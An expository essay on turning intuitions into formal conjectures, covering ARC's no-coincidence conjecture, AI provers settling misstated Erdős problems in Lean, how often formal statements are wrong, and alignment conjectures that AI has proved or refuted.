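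Pushing each number in the draft to its limit can reveal a hidden equivalence. Changing 99% to 100% in the no-coincidence conjecture turns it into the claim that NP = coNP, so the 1% allowance has to stay. A reader pointed out that the allowance would also disappear if exactly 1% of random circuits had the property P. The verifier V would have to accept all of those circuits and could accept no more than 1% in total, so it could not wrongly accept any circuit, making the task as hard as in the 100% version. The reader asked whether the 99% should apply only to circuits that lack P. Hilton replied that the two wordings are equivalent if the share of circuits with P tends to zero, which ARC thinks very likely, and agreed that the reader's wording was a bit more natural.

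### What failure would mean

The no-coincidence conjecture adds two requirements to Gowers's principle: the reason must fit into a text of polynomial length, and one algorithm must be able to check all such texts in polynomial time. If some circuits with P had only exponentially long explanations, the conjecture would be false but Gowers's principle could still be true. That would be a bigger problem for ARC's plans, which depend on explanations an algorithm can use. A refutation would therefore be stronger evidence against ARC's version of the intuition than against Gowers's.

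One reader expected some reasons to be too long. In any formal system, some provable statements have only astronomically long proofs, and the reader thought it would be an enormous coincidence if none of these statements were also outrageous. ARC answered that a reason can be a heuristic argument, and that V doesn't have to treat its advice as a proof. The reader replied that any formal system for heuristic arguments would have blind spots of its own. Even if the reader is right, the objection counts mostly against the polynomial limits, which Gowers's principle doesn't include.

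ARC would learn less from a proof of the conjecture than from a refutation, because it thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. For example, a verifier might separate the circuits by a method that has nothing to do with explanations.

### What a proof or a refutation would take

Unfortunately, a refutation would be extremely hard to find, because it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP (here P is the complexity class).

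Another reader noticed that the conjecture can't be refuted in the obvious way, by describing an infinite family of circuits that have P but no short explanation. Showing that the family is a counterexample requires a proof that all its members have P, and that proof can serve as the advice. For example, one general argument shows that all circuits that flip every input bit have P, so the advice for any of them can consist of that argument and the circuit's size. A verifier that checks ordinary mathematical proofs would accept this advice, and would never wrongly accept a circuit if the axioms of mathematics are consistent.

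The reader concluded that there can never be a proven counterexample. ARC replied that this seems to apply only to constructive proofs, because someone might show that every V misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. For example, a counting argument shows that most functions on n bits have no small circuit, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but it doesn't identify any such function.

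ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms (they can neither prove nor refute it), because it is hard to rule out circuits that have P by luck. For n = 20, multiplying the number of circuits by the probability of P for a random permutation gives an expected number of lucky circuits below 10^(−385,000), and the figure is even smaller for larger n. Nobody expects such a circuit to exist, but a tiny expected number doesn't prove that there are none. The mathematician John Conway called statements like this "probvious", and the belief that π is normal is similar.

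This makes it less clear what "checkable" means. If only proofs from the standard axioms can settle a conjecture, the no-coincidence conjecture may not be well-posed, even though all its terms are defined. Much simpler statements can have the same problem. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, warns that any of them could be independent of the axioms of the proof checker Lean, in which case the task has no solution.

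Researchers could still test a specific verifier. Once someone specifies V and a limit on advice length, others can look for a circuit with P that V never accepts, or for a method that produces accepted advice for many random circuits. If years of such attempts failed, people might trust V as they trust a cipher nobody has broken. But breaking one verifier would not refute the conjecture, because another might work.

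### Does it imply the practical claim?

The commenter who sketched a version for transformers wanted the no-coincidence conjecture to imply ARC's concrete goal, or even to be equivalent to it. But the conjecture covers only reversible circuits, so it does not imply that goal.

ARC's post uses the conjecture differently, as a more concrete statement of the general belief that leads ARC to expect trained networks to have explanations. A refutation would weaken that belief and therefore ARC's reason for expecting to explain networks. A proof would support the belief but would not establish anything about a particular network.

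That is a reasonable use for a conjecture, but it doesn't answer the commenter's point. To get from circuits to a useful result about GPT-4, ARC would need at least two more premises: that the network's low loss is outrageous in the same sense as P, and that somebody can find the explanation in a reasonable time. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is much closer to the practical claim, because it covers every architecture, including transformers, and its train-and-explain variant requires an algorithm that finds the explanations. But the MSP does worse on the first test, since sampling would satisfy it if not for the undefined word "mechanistic".

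### An AI solves the problem as written

Mathematicians working on a misstated problem can often guess what its author meant, but an automatic prover works from the formal statement it receives, so an error in that statement can determine the result.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In late November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 and wrote its proof in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that this took hours.

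Problem 124 starts with different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can every sufficiently large whole number be written as a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power at most once?

The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, 3, 4 and 7 each contribute their own 1, and the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. For any entry a above 1 and each of the three numbers d, the powers of d that are less than a add up to at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). Since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, all the entries smaller than a add up to at least a − 1. Brown's criterion then shows that every positive whole number is a sum of entries, using each entry at most once.

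If 1 does not count, the smaller entries may add up to only a − 4, and this argument fails. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed this harder version in 1996, with the extra condition that the numbers have no common factor. They proved it for 3, 4 and 7.

Aristotle solved the easier version. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Bloom confirmed that Erdős had asked this version in two problem collections from 1997, but thought few people had seriously worked on it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. If so, the proof was correct and the formal statement matched a published problem, but that problem was not the one Erdős meant, and no proof checker could have caught the mistake. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now lists the two versions as separate formal statements.

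*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an AI proof settled one reading of a vague question before anyone was sure it was the intended one. After participants in the website's forum agreed on the intended reading, GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to cover it.

### How often formal statements are wrong

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Experts in Lean and in the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 statements that did not match their intended meaning. At least 83% of these errors arose when somebody translated an accurate informal statement into Lean. The rest came from causes such as unstated conventions in the informal statement and mistakes in the source.

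An audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had changed slightly but were at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. The sample contained no open conjectures, where mistakes may be harder to notice because there is no known proof to compare with the statement.

In problem 978, Erdős asked whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values that are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If k = 3, infinitely many values would have to be divisible by no prime, which is impossible for a cubic polynomial. Erdős presumably did not mean to include this case. After several attempts to formalise the question, mathematicians added three conditions, including k > 3.

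AI provers also help find such errors. The collection's maintainers regularly run provers on its statements and their negations, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that the results mainly expose misstatements. The maintainers also add easy consequences of each new definition as tests, because a disproof of something obviously true shows that the definition is wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of Erdős problem 480, whose formal statement had m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. *h1* (2026) reports a prover's solutions to eight problems from the collection, two of which needed corrected statements.

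It helps to agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model produced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and checked it in Lean. The proof established C and D, two of the four statements in the official description of a million-dollar prize problem. OpenAI took the formal statement almost unchanged from the existing collection, so it had not tailored the statement to the proof. The official wording still matters because C and D allow an outside force to act on the fluid, while A and B concern fluids without one, so proving C and D does not refute A or B.

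### Alignment conjectures that AI has settled

AI had also settled at least two precise conjectures from alignment research by December 2026. Lorell used AI models to prove the conjecture about deterministic natural latents, and an OpenAI model refuted the stronger version of the MSP. The refutation rules out one way of avoiding the word "mechanistic", but the principle itself remains open.

After Lorell announced the proof, one reader warned that an AI might have proved something other than what Lorell meant. Another reader had already formalised the conjecture independently, without AI, and with a little extra code Lorell's proof also established that version. Two people can make the same mistake, but agreement between independent formalisations is much better evidence that the formal statement says what was meant than rereading the same file.

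A difference between the formal statement and the intended one is easy to miss. In a later extension to more than two variables, a contributor checked the definitions and was satisfied with them, but then noticed that the proof covered a weaker kind of latent than intended. The weaker kind only has to be recoverable from all the variables except one, while the intended kind has to be recoverable from any single variable. These conditions are the same for two variables, so the difference did not arise in the original conjecture. The contributor then proved the intended version too.

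Such errors are probably more common in alignment than in number theory. *OEIS Open* describes the risk as relatively low for its conjectures because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. Alignment conjectures involve policies, explanations and random networks, which often need new definitions.

### A hypothesis that failed for more than its wording

A refutation is more informative when the obvious repairs fail too. In a paper for a 2026 conference, Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues proposed the low-norm Nullstellensatz hypothesis, which concerns how efficiently one can derive an equation from simpler ones. For example, if 1 − x = 0 and 1 − y = 0, then 1 − xy = 0, because

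1 − xy = 1 · (1 − x) + x · (1 − y).

The multipliers here are 1 and x. The size of a derivation is the total size of the coefficients in its multipliers, here 2. The same method for a product of n variables gives a derivation of size n. For a set of equations called the AND code, the hypothesis was that the smallest derivation is always at most polynomially larger than the total size of the coefficients in the equation being derived.

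Jin's *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* (2026) refuted this on 28 May with a case where the required norm is exponential. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the core idea, and Jin checked and reorganised the proof. Three days later, Alex Lombardi, who had helped to propose the hypothesis, posted more examples in *Counterexamples to the Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis* (2026). Lombardi notes that some of them refute generalisations that would also have been enough for the original purpose. This is evidence against the idea behind the hypothesis as well as its exact wording, although it does not rule out every repair.

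### Formalising too early

A conjecture can attract effort because it is precise, even if it captures the wrong notion. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on that conjecture before publishing their flawed proof. In October 2025, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* still listed finding the right measure of error as one of the next steps. One person who later worked on the problem with AI enjoyed the challenge but doubted that the problem mattered much to the wider research programme. AI provers could make this worse by making it easy to produce theorems about a notion that nobody needs.

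People may not discover what they disagree about until somebody writes a draft. ARC had the impression that some researchers shared its intuition about surprising structure and others did not. After ARC published the conjecture, readers asked whether "coincidence" includes arbitrary facts, whether a reason has to be a proof, and what the 99% refers to. The conjecture also gave theoretical computer scientists a definite claim to dispute, and an ARC researcher reported that many of them think it is false.

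In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a similar benefit from the MSP. The MSP produced concrete technical problems, and progress on them clarified the larger philosophical picture, which led to more technical progress. This is ARC's own account, but ARC has also been willing to drop formal statements that turned out to be uninteresting, as it did with triangle counting and two drafts about circuits.

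The main danger therefore seems to be getting attached to a draft. Provers make it easier to find out that a draft is trivial or false, but they can't check whether it expresses what people meant. With an Erdős problem, one can at least compare the formal statement with a published text. An alignment intuition may have no such text, so the people who hold it have to judge each draft themselves.

Waiting to state a precise conjecture about mechanistic anomaly detection also has a drawback. Without one, Winer and the colleagues who are more optimistic about the approach may be arguing about different claims.
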